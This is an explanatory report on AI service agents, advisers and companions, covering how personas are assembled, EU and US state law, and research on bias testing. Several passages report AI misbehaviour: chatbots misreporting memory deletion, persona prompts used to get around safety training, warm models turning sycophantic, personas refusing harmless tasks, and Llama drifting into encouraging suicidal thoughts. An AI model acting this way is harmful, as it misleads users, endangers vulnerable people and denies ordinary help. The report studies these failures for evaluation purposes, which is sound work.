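# Bias testing, human oversight and appeals for AI service agents, advisers and companions

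## What AI personas are and what they decide

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies that offer one to the public usually give it a name, a role, a manner of speaking and a set of instructions, so that the user meets one consistent character, such as a returns clerk called Robin or a friend who asks each evening how the day went. This character is called a persona. The company that develops the model is the provider, and the company that puts the persona in front of users is the deployer. OpenAI and Meta are both, while a shop or a bank usually rents its model from another company.

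Designers were writing characters for talking software long before language models arrived. Desai, Dubiel and colleagues explain in *Personas Evolved* (2025) that in older systems a designer built a character, such as a doctor or a fitness trainer, for a set purpose, and the software matched whatever the user typed to one of a list of expected requests. A language model composes each answer afresh, which makes the character far more flexible and much harder to predict. Language models also make characters easy to create. On the site Character.ai, anyone can make one by filling in a name, a description, a tagline and a greeting. Desai and colleagues complain that researchers use "persona", "agent" and "character" interchangeably. It is useful to distinguish a persona, which is the character a user meets, from an agent, which is software that can do things such as move money or send an email,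 although many personas are now also agents.

### How a company assembles a persona

Six layers usually contribute to what the user sees, and different companies control them.

| Layer | What it contributes | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Writes the text; its training sets its abilities, habits and built-in refusals | Provider |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every conversation: name, tone, rules, topics to avoid | Deployer, within the provider's terms of use |
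| Memory | Facts from earlier conversations that the software inserts into later ones | Deployer, or the provider if it supplies the feature; users can often delete entries |
| Retrieved documents | Policies, product pages and account records that the software looks up | Deployer |
| Tools | Connections that let the model search an order database, issue a refund or book a flight | Deployer sets the limits; outside companies run many of the services |
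| Output filters | Separate checks that can block or replace a reply before the user sees it | Provider and deployer, often one filter each |

At every turn, the software combines the system prompt, any relevant memories and documents, and the conversation so far into one long text, which it passes to the model. If the model outputs a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. When the model produces a reply, the software passes it through the filters and on to the user. All customers use the same model, and only the text it receives differs between them.

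Small changes to the wording of a system prompt can shift a model's biases as well as its tone. Anthropic's 2025 system prompt for Claude Opus 4 included an instruction never to open a reply by praising the user's question. A deployer could write the opposite instruction in a minute.

Meta controls nearly every part of its personal agent, Muse, which runs on Meta's own model, Muse Spark, inside a private virtual machine. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, describes a second agent, Sentinel, that checks whether Muse is doing anything online that the user has not approved. A retailer that rents a model has less control, because it can rewrite its prompt and refund rules but cannot inspect the model's training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* lists the difficulty of getting relevant information from model developers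 and vendors as one of the obstacles to assessing a chatbot's risks.

The bottom layer can also change without the user noticing. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, ran on the GPT-6 Astra model when the company unveiled them in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. By December, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) described a system that routes different tasks to different, cheaper models. The name on the screen stayed the same. A Dot tested in September may now have a different combination of layers, and a result for one combination is only weak evidence about the next.

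### Personality and personalization

An AI persona can have both personality and personalization, which people often confuse. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), a brief for the privacy non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, defines personality as human-like traits and behaviors, such as being friendly, concise or skeptical. It defines personalization as features that adapt to an individual user's preferences, behavior, history or context.

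Their examples come from the companies' own announcements. The nine voices OpenAI offered for ChatGPT, including one "composed and direct" and another "animated and earnest", are examples of personality. Meta AI provides an example of personalization when it suggests an omelette to a user who turns out to be vegan, then leaves out the eggs next time. Either can exist without the other. A bank's assistant may have little personality and still draw on ten years of the customer's spending, while a flirtatious pirate on a companion site may have no information about the user.

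Personality and personalization also carry different risks. Berrick and Gray connect personality with manipulation, over-reliance and emotional dependency, and note that these can arise without any stored data. Personalization raises questions of privacy and consent, and it lets a system act on guesses. They give the example of a system inferring that a user has a low income from where the user lives.

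A tester checking whether a persona treats people alike can examine a fixed personality by talking to it. To examine personalization, the tester has to build up different user histories and see where the answers differ. Answers can still differ between users when memory is off because, as Berrick and Gray point out, every language model responds to the individual prompt. A name at the end of a message or a phrase in dialect gives the model information about the sender.

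The two may not stay separate for long. The Future of Privacy Forum expects companions with personalities based on the user's data, such as one that reads a new user's social media activity and starts out with matching political leanings.

### Service agents, advisers and companions

A service agent handles customers' requests and can often act on them, for example by granting or refusing a refund, a rebooking or a fee waiver. A wrong decision has a date and usually a cost in money, and somebody can reverse it.

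An adviser gives guidance on money, health or law and leaves the decision to the user. Its errors are hard to trace because they take effect through the user's own choice. Someone who picks the wrong pension after a chat with an adviser has no refusal to appeal against, and may not learn of the mistake for twenty years. A tester has to check what the advice left out as well as what it said.

A companion sustains a social or emotional relationship over many conversations, and the harm it does may not appear in any single message. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) analyze traits that only show over time. One is that the relationship has no natural end. Some users of the companion app Replika have reported guilt at the thought of abandoning their companion by deleting or neglecting the account. Another is that the company can withdraw the product from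 people who have grown attached to it. Knox and colleagues offer most of their causal claims as hypotheses to test, and they allow that companions may also improve well-being. But their analysis shows that reviewing individual replies, however carefully, is the wrong way to look for this kind of harm.

They also define a companion by what it does for the user, whatever its designer intended. By that definition, ChatGPT is a companion to people who turn to it for company, though statutes on companion chatbots use their own definitions. A persona can also change roles within a conversation. For example, a pharmacy's service agent that reorders a prescription becomes an adviser when the customer asks whether the pills are safe to take with alcohol.

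Personal agents such as Muse and Dots mix the roles by design. They work for the user, not the shop, and with permission they browse, send emails and make purchases. For example, an agent can advise the user on which blender to buy and then pay for it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* adds that the agent learns from conversations. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes its mascot as fluffy and rosy-cheeked, and reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. That fee would give Meta a stake in whether the user buys.

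### How many people use them

General assistants have the largest reported user numbers. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion active users in 2026 after gaining 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In early December Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, put weekly users at about 1.2 billion and paying subscribers at more than 100 million, counting both individual and business plans.

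Personal agents are newer and have fewer users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse since September 8, and that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Not everyone who set up an agent used it regularly. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data from a few weeks after the launch showing that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. OpenAI first offered Dots on a $100 monthly plan, then opened them on December 2 to subscribers paying $20 a month and to users in Europe.

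The best figure for companions is older. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of media, that 52% of American teenagers interacted with AI companions at least a few times a month. None of these figures includes users of the refund and booking agents that businesses run on their own websites. Most of those users came for something like a refund and did not choose to use AI.

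That population may soon include other AI agents. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard that would let personal agents deal directly with a business's agents. A business's agent could then refuse a refund requested by a customer's agent before any person hears of it.

### Decisions that users seldom notice

Many of an AI persona's decisions, unlike a refused refund, do not look like decisions. For example, the persona may decline a topic and steer the conversation elsewhere, so the user never learns that a rule applied.

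Age checks are a good example. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that Meta limits Muse to people aged 18 and over, and other services may apply time limits or tamer content to minors. These rules require a way to tell adults from minors. Methods differ in reliability and in how much private information they require, and a wrong guess puts an adult under a child's rules or the reverse.

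A chatbot with memory chooses what to keep, what to infer and what to bring up again. When a user asks it to delete a fact, it can give an inaccurate account of what it has done, so the Future of Privacy Forum recommends testing whether a deleted memory is gone or only temporarily suppressed. An agent with access to email also decides what to disclose. Berrick and Gray give the example of an agent that includes a user's health status in a message to a colleague.

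A persona may also decide not to transfer a customer to a human. For example, a customer asks for a human, the persona offers to help instead, and the customer gives up after two more exchanges. The company may well count the conversation as resolved in its statistics.

### One refund request from start to finish

Robin is a fictional refund agent at Alder & Finch, a fictional homeware retailer that rents its AI model from a provider. Robin can look up orders, approve or refuse refunds of up to $200, and escalate cases to staff. Larger refunds always go to staff. The retailer accepts returns for any reason within 30 days and refunds faulty goods for a year.

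Denise, a customer, bought a coffee machine for $180. On day 41 she writes that it "just went cold on me" and asks for her money back. The software fetches her order and searches the retailer's policies, but finds only the 30-day return rule. It would have found the page on faulty goods if she had written "defective". Robin, the AI persona, applies the 30-day rule correctly, apologizes and refuses the refund.

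A matched-pair audit could have caught this before release. In such an audit, testers send requests that differ only in a cue to the customer's group and compare the results. Robin would have passed an audit that varied only the name, because the search fails whether the customer is called Denise or Margaret. Varying the dialect or fluency of the complaint would have exposed the fault, because only customers who know the shop's vocabulary get refunds. This is a quality-of-service harm, meaning that the system works less well for some groups than for others, even though nobody wrote a rule against them.

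Human oversight means the arrangements by which people can watch, approve, stop or reverse what a system does, and it applies while Robin is working. The $200 limit is one such arrangement, but it doesn't help Denise because it protects the retailer from paying out too much and doesn't catch wrong refusals. A supervisor who read a sample of refusals each week would be more likely to catch the mistake, if Alder & Finch keeps an action log, which is a record, separate from the model's own account, of what Robin was asked, looked up and did. In Denise's case, the log would show a complaint about a broken machine but no search result about faults.

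Denise now asks to speak to a person. If Robin repeats the policy, her appeal ends there. If Robin escalates, the outcome depends on what the staff member can see and do. A staff member who sees only a one-line summary reading "outside return window, refused" is likely to agree with the refusal. If they have the full log, Denise's original message and the authority to overrule Robin, they can find the right page and refund the $180.

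The retailer is responsible for the fix because it controls the document search. If the search had found the right page and the model had misread it, Alder & Finch could have rewritten its prompt, tried another model or complained to the provider. In either case, Denise's refund doesn't help earlier customers who described a fault in everyday words and took the refusal as final. Someone would have to search the log to find them.

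## Which personas the law covers

A persona can fall under several laws or almost none, depending mostly on what it does and for whom. No law sorts personas into service agents, advisers and companions. The European Union requires almost any AI system that talks to people to identify itself as an AI, and adds heavier duties for a list of sensitive uses. Colorado and California regulate automated decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and housing. Twelve American states regulate companion chatbots.

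| Law | Start date | Service agent | Adviser | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duty to disclose the AI | August 2, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 | Only for a listed use, such as assessing creditworthiness | Only for a listed use | Rarely |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Only if it materially influences a decision in a listed field | Usually not, if it only informs | Usually not |
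| California's rules on automated decisions | January 1, 2027 | Only if it makes a listed decision without real human involvement | Usually not | Usually not |
| Companion laws with narrower definitions (California, Georgia, Hawaii, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington) | In force in California, Hawaii and New York; 2027 in the others | Usually not | Only if it also sustains a relationship | Yes |
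| Companion laws with broader definitions (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska) | 2027 | Usually exempt as a business chatbot | Often, unless an exception applies | Yes |

### Telling Europeans that they face an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the provider of a system that interacts directly with people to make sure they know it is an AI. This duty is the same for service agents, advisers and companions. It has applied since August 2, 2026, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) confirms that this summer's amendments to the Act did not change that date.

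The main exception is for cases where a reasonably attentive person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. A cartoon robot might qualify, but Robin, the fictional refund agent with a human first name and a habit of apologizing, probably would not. Under the Act, a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name can also count as the provider. Alder & Finch may therefore have this duty itself, even though it rents the model.

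A separate rule requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems that were on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply.

### When a persona becomes high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties, including risk management and technical documentation, apply to high-risk systems. A system that is not part of a regulated product such as a machine is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The list includes certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Most service agents and companions are not high-risk because the list does not include ordinary customer service or companionship.

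Annex III classes as high-risk those systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. A bank's service agent that explains overdraft charges is not high-risk, but it becomes so if the bank uses it to assess loan applicants, even though its name and cheerful manner stay the same. Annex III also covers systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and those used to decide eligibility for essential public benefits.

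Annex III also covers systems that recognize emotions from biometric data, so a companion that judged a user's mood from face or tone of voice might count as high-risk. Analyzing typed words alone would not make a companion high-risk on this ground. Companions outside the high-risk category must still follow the Act's bans. One of these, in force since February 2025, prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behavior and cause significant harm.

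A provider can argue that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Providers can't make this argument for a system that profiles people, so it is hard to use for credit scoring. Lewis Silkin notes that a provider making the argument must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and still register the system in an EU database.

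The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act, came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation has until August 2, 2028.

Many existing systems may stay outside the high-risk duties for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system on the market before December 2, 2027 comes under these duties only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A lending agent launched next spring could therefore come under the duties when it gets a new underlying model, if that change counts as a substantial modification. Companies replace those models often, as OpenAI did with Dots within three months.

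The Omnibus also changed who supervises personas. The European Commission's AI Office alone now supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. That should put OpenAI's Dots under the AI Office. A national authority would normally supervise a shop's refund agent that runs on another company's model.

### Colorado's list of decisions

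In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, SB 24-205, which would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The new law drops that duty and applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes it as mainly a notice and transparency law, with existing anti-discrimination law applying to automated decisions.

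The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Most of the law's duties apply only when ADMT "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. The decision must concern education, employment, residential property, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. A worse price can count as well as a refusal, if it is likely to materially limit a person's access to one of these.

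The law has a separate exclusion for chatbots. A system that communicates in natural language to inform people, answer their questions or make recommendations is not ADMT if nobody markets, configures or intends it for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in one. An AI mortgage adviser that explains fixed and variable rates can meet both conditions. If a lender configures it to screen applicants, it fails the first condition, even if the policy on the lender's website forbids that use.

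The law would not cover most advisers even without the exclusion, because the company has not decided anything about the user. The exclusion matters more for a persona used close to a real decision, such as a bank's assistant that answers questions on the page where customers apply for a loan.

The law also exempts routine processes unless they materially influence access to a listed field. The statute's examples include scheduling, communicating decisions and customer service triage. The exemption therefore covers a bank's agent that sorts complaints into queues, but not one that rejects a loan application. Fraud prevention, advertising and product recommendations are exempt too.

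The law is narrower in two of the listed fields, insurance and health care. Insurers already subject to Colorado's law on insurance algorithms count as compliant with SB 26-189 in their insurance business. Most of SB 26-189 does not apply to hospitals, health plans and others covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, but they must still give patients a general notice, and some have further duties over financial assistance. A start-up with a symptom-checking app may well fall outside HIPAA and so not qualify for that exemption. Small companies get no general relief. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the law applies to organizations of any size, including non-profits.

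The attorney general's rules will determine how much a human decision-maker's involvement affects whether the law covers a persona. The state published a first draft on August 11 and an interim draft on October 6, held a hearing on October 26 and must adopt final rules by January 1. Under the interim draft, if a decision-maker reviewed an output about a person and then reached a decision consistent with it, the output is presumed to have materially influenced that decision unless the company can show otherwise. The company could do so by proving, for example, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

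Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful loan officer who agrees with the software for independent reasons would trigger it just as a careless one would. That is true, but the lender is usually the only party with evidence of how the officer decided, so it makes sense to ask the lender to produce it. Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude fixed if-then cut-offs from covered ADMT. A lender's agent that rejected everyone below a set income would then be outside the law.

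### xAI's lawsuit

A court order may delay enforcement in Colorado even if the law takes effect on time. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department filed its own complaint on April 24. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, the department argued that the act's disclosure requirements compelled speech and that its discrimination provisions required companies to take race and sex into account.

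Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcing the state's 2024 AI act, and on April 27 a federal magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, barred him from enforcing it over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the order, which also covers any law replacing the act in the same legislative session, so it applies to SB 26-189.

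Two law firms disagree about xAI's deadline for requesting the injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine put it at June 11, four weeks after the new law was signed. McDermott puts it four weeks after Colorado adopts its final rules, which would push any ruling into 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on October 8 that the case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended.

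If the order is still in place on January 1, companies will have duties under SB 26-189 that nobody can enforce for the time being, because only the attorney general can enforce them and the statute gives consumers no new right to sue. A lender that ignored the law in January could not be penalized for that month even if xAI later lost. The attorney general has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but Crenshaw complains that this promise is not binding.

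### California and the person in the loop

California's rules are part of its consumer privacy law and cover fewer systems. They define automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal information and wholly or substantially replaces human decision-making (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). Substantial replacement means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

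Suppose a bank's persona interviews a loan applicant and recommends a refusal, and a trained loan officer studies the file and agrees. California's ADMT rules do not cover the system, because of the officer's review. Colorado's rules probably do, because the recommendation helped to shape the outcome. If the officer approves the recommendation without studying the file, both states' rules apply.

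The rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and health care. Unlike Colorado's law, they do not cover insurance or government benefits. They apply only to businesses that meet one of the privacy law's thresholds, which Zweifel-Keegan gives as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

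The final text no longer mentions AI by name, and one commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms AI to avoid the rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that fits the definition, including AI. *California Finalizes CCPA Regulations for Automated Decision-Making Technology*, by Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, gives the start date as April 1, 2027, but DLA Piper and Zweifel-Keegan, both writing later, give January 1 of that year, the same day as Colorado.

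### Twelve definitions of a companion

The companion laws cover an AI persona because of its relationship with the user, even if it makes no decisions. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the statutes that states had passed by September. New York's, California's and Hawaii's are in force. The other nine take effect in 2027, with Colorado's and Connecticut's starting on January 1. More may follow, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

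Most of the statutes cover bots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. California's test is whether the system is capable of meeting a user's social needs, so a company cannot avoid the law just by marketing a companion as something else. New York's definition is based on specific behaviors, covering systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A companion that never brought up feelings itself might fall outside it.

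Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader wording that covers any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. Taken literally, that describes nearly every persona. General assistants such as ChatGPT and advisers that discuss only tax fit much more easily under these five laws than under New York's.

All the statutes except Hawaii's exempt chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game, and this exemption keeps refund agents out. California exempts bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service, so a retailer's agent that also chatted with lonely customers every evening would be hard to fit within the exemption. Personal agents such as Muse, which has a fluffy mascot, are also hard to classify because they run errands but also remember their users.

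All 12 laws require the provider to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Some require this at the start of a conversation and others at intervals, often with stricter terms for minors. Washington also requires providers to prevent a bot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, a rule that several other states apply only to minors. Because of the business exception, these laws mostly do not require Robin to tell Denise that it is an AI. California has a separate statute, in force since 2019, against using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something, but Robin's refusal to refund a coffee machine is not a sale.

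Ten of the 12 laws, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, add protections for minors. In most of the ten, these protections apply when the provider knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor, but Colorado and Georgia also require reasonable efforts to estimate age. All 12 laws require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

A few provisions apply to advisers based on what they claim to be. Several companion laws forbid bots from posing as mental health professionals, and at least eight further state laws specifically cover mental health bots. Colorado's companion law, HB 26-1263, extends the ban to other licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys. Whether a bot that gives poor legal guidance breaks that law may depend on whether it calls itself a lawyer.

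China has also treated human-like services as a separate category. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft measures for AI products that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, a description that fits companions much better than refund agents.

### Federal pressure on the states

The federal government has challenged state AI laws but has not displaced them. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order directing the US attorney general to challenge state laws that conflicted with its "minimally burdensome" approach, and the Justice Department's complaint in Colorado followed from that policy. Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so the executive order could not do it alone. As Mills noted in October, there was no federal AI law.

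The administration tried again in July 2026 with a proposal against state laws it regards as ideological. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that the proposal named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier. The companion laws do not rest on such a ban, so the objection does not easily apply to them.

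### Refunds and advice fall between the laws

Almost none of these rules cover Denise's refund for a coffee machine. It falls in none of the fields on Colorado's or California's list, and Annex III does not mention refunds. If she lived in France, Alder & Finch would have to make clear that Robin was an AI, but the high-risk duties would not apply. Legislators had a reason to put higher-stakes decisions such as mortgages first. But a service agent can repeat the same small mistake thousands of times, and no single refusal is serious enough to trigger the laws on automated decisions.

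The gap for advisers is harder to defend, because the stakes can be as high as in any listed decision. Under Colorado's SB 26-189, a lender will have to explain a loan refusal to the applicant if ADMT materially influenced the decision, but an adviser that talks the same person out of applying will usually have no obligations, even though the person also ends up without the loan.

SB 26-189 leaves existing rights under discrimination and consumer protection law intact, so those laws still apply to both. Complying with SB 26-189 is no defense to a claim under them. But a customer like Denise can see only her own conversations, and showing that Robin refuses one ethnic group more often than another would take evidence from many customers' conversations.

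## How a persona changes a model's answers

AI providers publish safety tests of their models, but Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Her* that these tests typically cover only a few standard roles, such as a helpful assistant or a shopping assistant, and leave out most of the characters on companion platforms. A retailer therefore needs to know whether the provider's results still hold when the model plays Robin.

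A persona can change how often a model insults people, refuses requests or makes mistakes, and the size of the change depends on the model and the task. A deployer should therefore test the persona it plans to release, with its real instructions, although the test can often be small.

### Early findings

For *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a model then behind ChatGPT, 90 personas, ranging from Muhammad Ali to "a bad person". They collected over half a million replies, many of them to requests to say something bad about a country, religion or profession. An automated tool scored each reply from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. The average was 0.11 with no persona and 0.62 for "a bad person". Dictators averaged 0.40, journalists 0.29 and businesspeople 0.15. These figures overstate the toxicity of a typical reply, because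 the researchers counted only the worst of five attempts. A shop would not give its refund agent the "bad person" persona, but personas that sound harmless, such as journalists, also raised the score.

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) told four models to adopt one of 19 demographic identities, then gave them reasoning questions from 24 datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. The correct answers did not depend on the identity, but GPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one, even though it rejected the stereotype when asked directly. In 58% of its errors as a disabled person, the model declined to answer. The other errors were wrong answers, which are harder to notice than refusals. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes barely helped.

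The results also varied between versions of the same model. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did worse on at least one dataset with 80% of the personas, the November version did so with all of them, and GPT-4 Turbo did so with 42%.

Demographic personas can also affect AI agents that carry out tasks. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports that personas unrelated to the task cut agents' performance by 26.2% in the worst case. Few companies give a refund agent a religious identity, but many give it a name that suggests a gender.

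### Smaller effects in some newer models

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that these worries are out of date. They measured how often 16 open models refused harmless classification tasks while playing one of 15 demographic personas. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused 87% of the time with a persona and about 75% of the time without one, so the persona explained only a small part of the problem. A later Llama 3.2 model refused 0.1% of the time. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that researchers had overestimated persona effects, and that the choice of model and task matters more.

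Google's Gemma models moved in the opposite direction. The first generation hardly ever refused, but the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refused 13% of the time with a persona and almost never without one, so tests without a persona would not have shown the increase.

Testing the underlying model catches some faults. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful. Demographic personas hardly changed the labels from GPT-OSS-120B, improved most of Mistral Medium's and worsened all of Qwen3-32B's. With or without a persona, all three models rated posts as more hateful than human annotators did.

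### Refusals and toxicity in four Chinese models

In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the 2023 toxicity experiment on Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. They combined translated personas with 240 social groups and six requests, ranging from "say something good about" a group to "say something toxic", and collected over 1.4 million replies.

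Where the persona's gender made a statistically significant difference, models refused more often when playing women than when playing men. Qwen showed this gap on all four negative requests, but Ernie showed it on only one.

Refusal rates also fell as the researchers repeated identical requests, from about 30% to below 20% for Qwen over ten attempts. The models had no memory of earlier attempts, so the repetition cannot have influenced their answers. The rates probably fell because refusal is partly random and the researchers counted a prompt as refused only if every attempt failed. A tester who sends each request once could easily mistake a chance refusal for a reliable one.

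Liu and colleagues measured a persona's effect on toxicity by dividing the model's score with the persona by its score without one. A "hateful" persona raised Qwen's toxicity about ninefold on the most hostile request, while strongly negative personas typically raised Hunyuan's by 30% at most. The largest increase, more than fortyfold for a "dreadful" persona on Ernie, can mislead because Ernie's starting score was close to zero. A rise from 0.005 to 0.2, for example, is fortyfold, but 0.2 is still a low score. Even so, the models differ enough that a persona's result on Hunyuan would be a poor guide to its behavior on Qwen.

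### Why a kinder persona does not make a model fair

If a nasty persona makes a model worse, a kind one might make it fairer. This would be a simple remedy, and some earlier research had found lower measured bias under agreeable and honest personas. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested the idea on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. They gave each model personas that were high or low in one of six personality traits, then measured bias in three ways.

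The first probe asked closed questions about a text that did not contain the answer. For example, the text might describe an old man and a young man leaving a meeting, and the question might ask which one forgot his password. The correct answer is always "unknown". The bias score is 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2*s* − 1), where *s* is the share of wrong answers that match the stereotype. The score is 0 if the model makes no errors or if its errors are split evenly between matching and contradicting the stereotype, and 100 if it always chooses the stereotyped answer.

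With no persona, GPT-4o-mini had bias scores of zero for race and gender but 70 for physical appearance. Personas mostly kept high scores high or raised them further. Under a low-honesty persona, Llama scored 100 for both physical appearance and social class. None of the 12 personas reduced bias consistently.

In the second probe, the models continued sentences about people from different groups, and software scored how positive the text was. Feng and colleagues calculated the average gap between groups. Suppose a model scores 0.5 when writing about one group and 0.3 about another. A cheerful persona might raise these scores to 0.7 and 0.5 but leave the gap at 0.2. Most of the 144 combinations of persona, subject and model showed no reliable change in the gap. In GPT-4o-mini, some personas narrowed the gap between racial groups by about 0.1, and some widened the gap between religious groups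 by about the same amount.

In the third probe, the models had to pair words for social groups with positive or negative words. A score of 1 means that every pairing follows the stereotype. Without a persona, the three models averaged 0.98, 1.00 and 0.93, and adding a persona usually changed nothing.

The probes disagree because they measure different things. Closed questions have a correct answer, and safety training has probably taught models to give it on closely watched subjects such as race. Open writing has a tone, which a persona can easily change. Word association leaves little room for a correct answer or a tone, so it shows stereotypes that the other probes can miss. Feng and colleagues infer that personas change the surface of a model's answers more than its underlying associations. But the word association test also relies on prompts and replies, so it cannot establish what happens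 inside the model. Feng and colleagues used short descriptions of traits, and they allow that named characters with a gender and a background might behave differently.

A cheerful persona might introduce a new bias, but a company that measured only tone would conclude that the persona had fixed its bias problem. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmer models were also more sycophantic, meaning that they tended to agree with users even when this made their answers less accurate.

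### The assistant axis

Persona effects may arise partly from how models represent characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it produces each word. The roles differed mainly along a single line, which the researchers call the assistant axis. The default assistant was near consultants and reviewers at one end, and ghosts and bards were at the other.

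They then changed the activations directly. Pushing a model towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around its safety training. Pushing it the other way made it more likely to answer as if it were not an AI. Qwen, in the role of an economist, gave its birthplace as São Paulo.

Roles further from the assistant tended to give more harmful answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A persona's distance from the assistant can therefore suggest that it needs closer testing, but cannot show whether it is safe.

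### Drift in long conversations

A model can also move along the axis during a conversation. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with models that had no assigned persona. The models stayed close to the default assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted when users discussed emotional problems or asked whether the AI was conscious. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. This drift matters most for companions, whose users often want to talk about their feelings.

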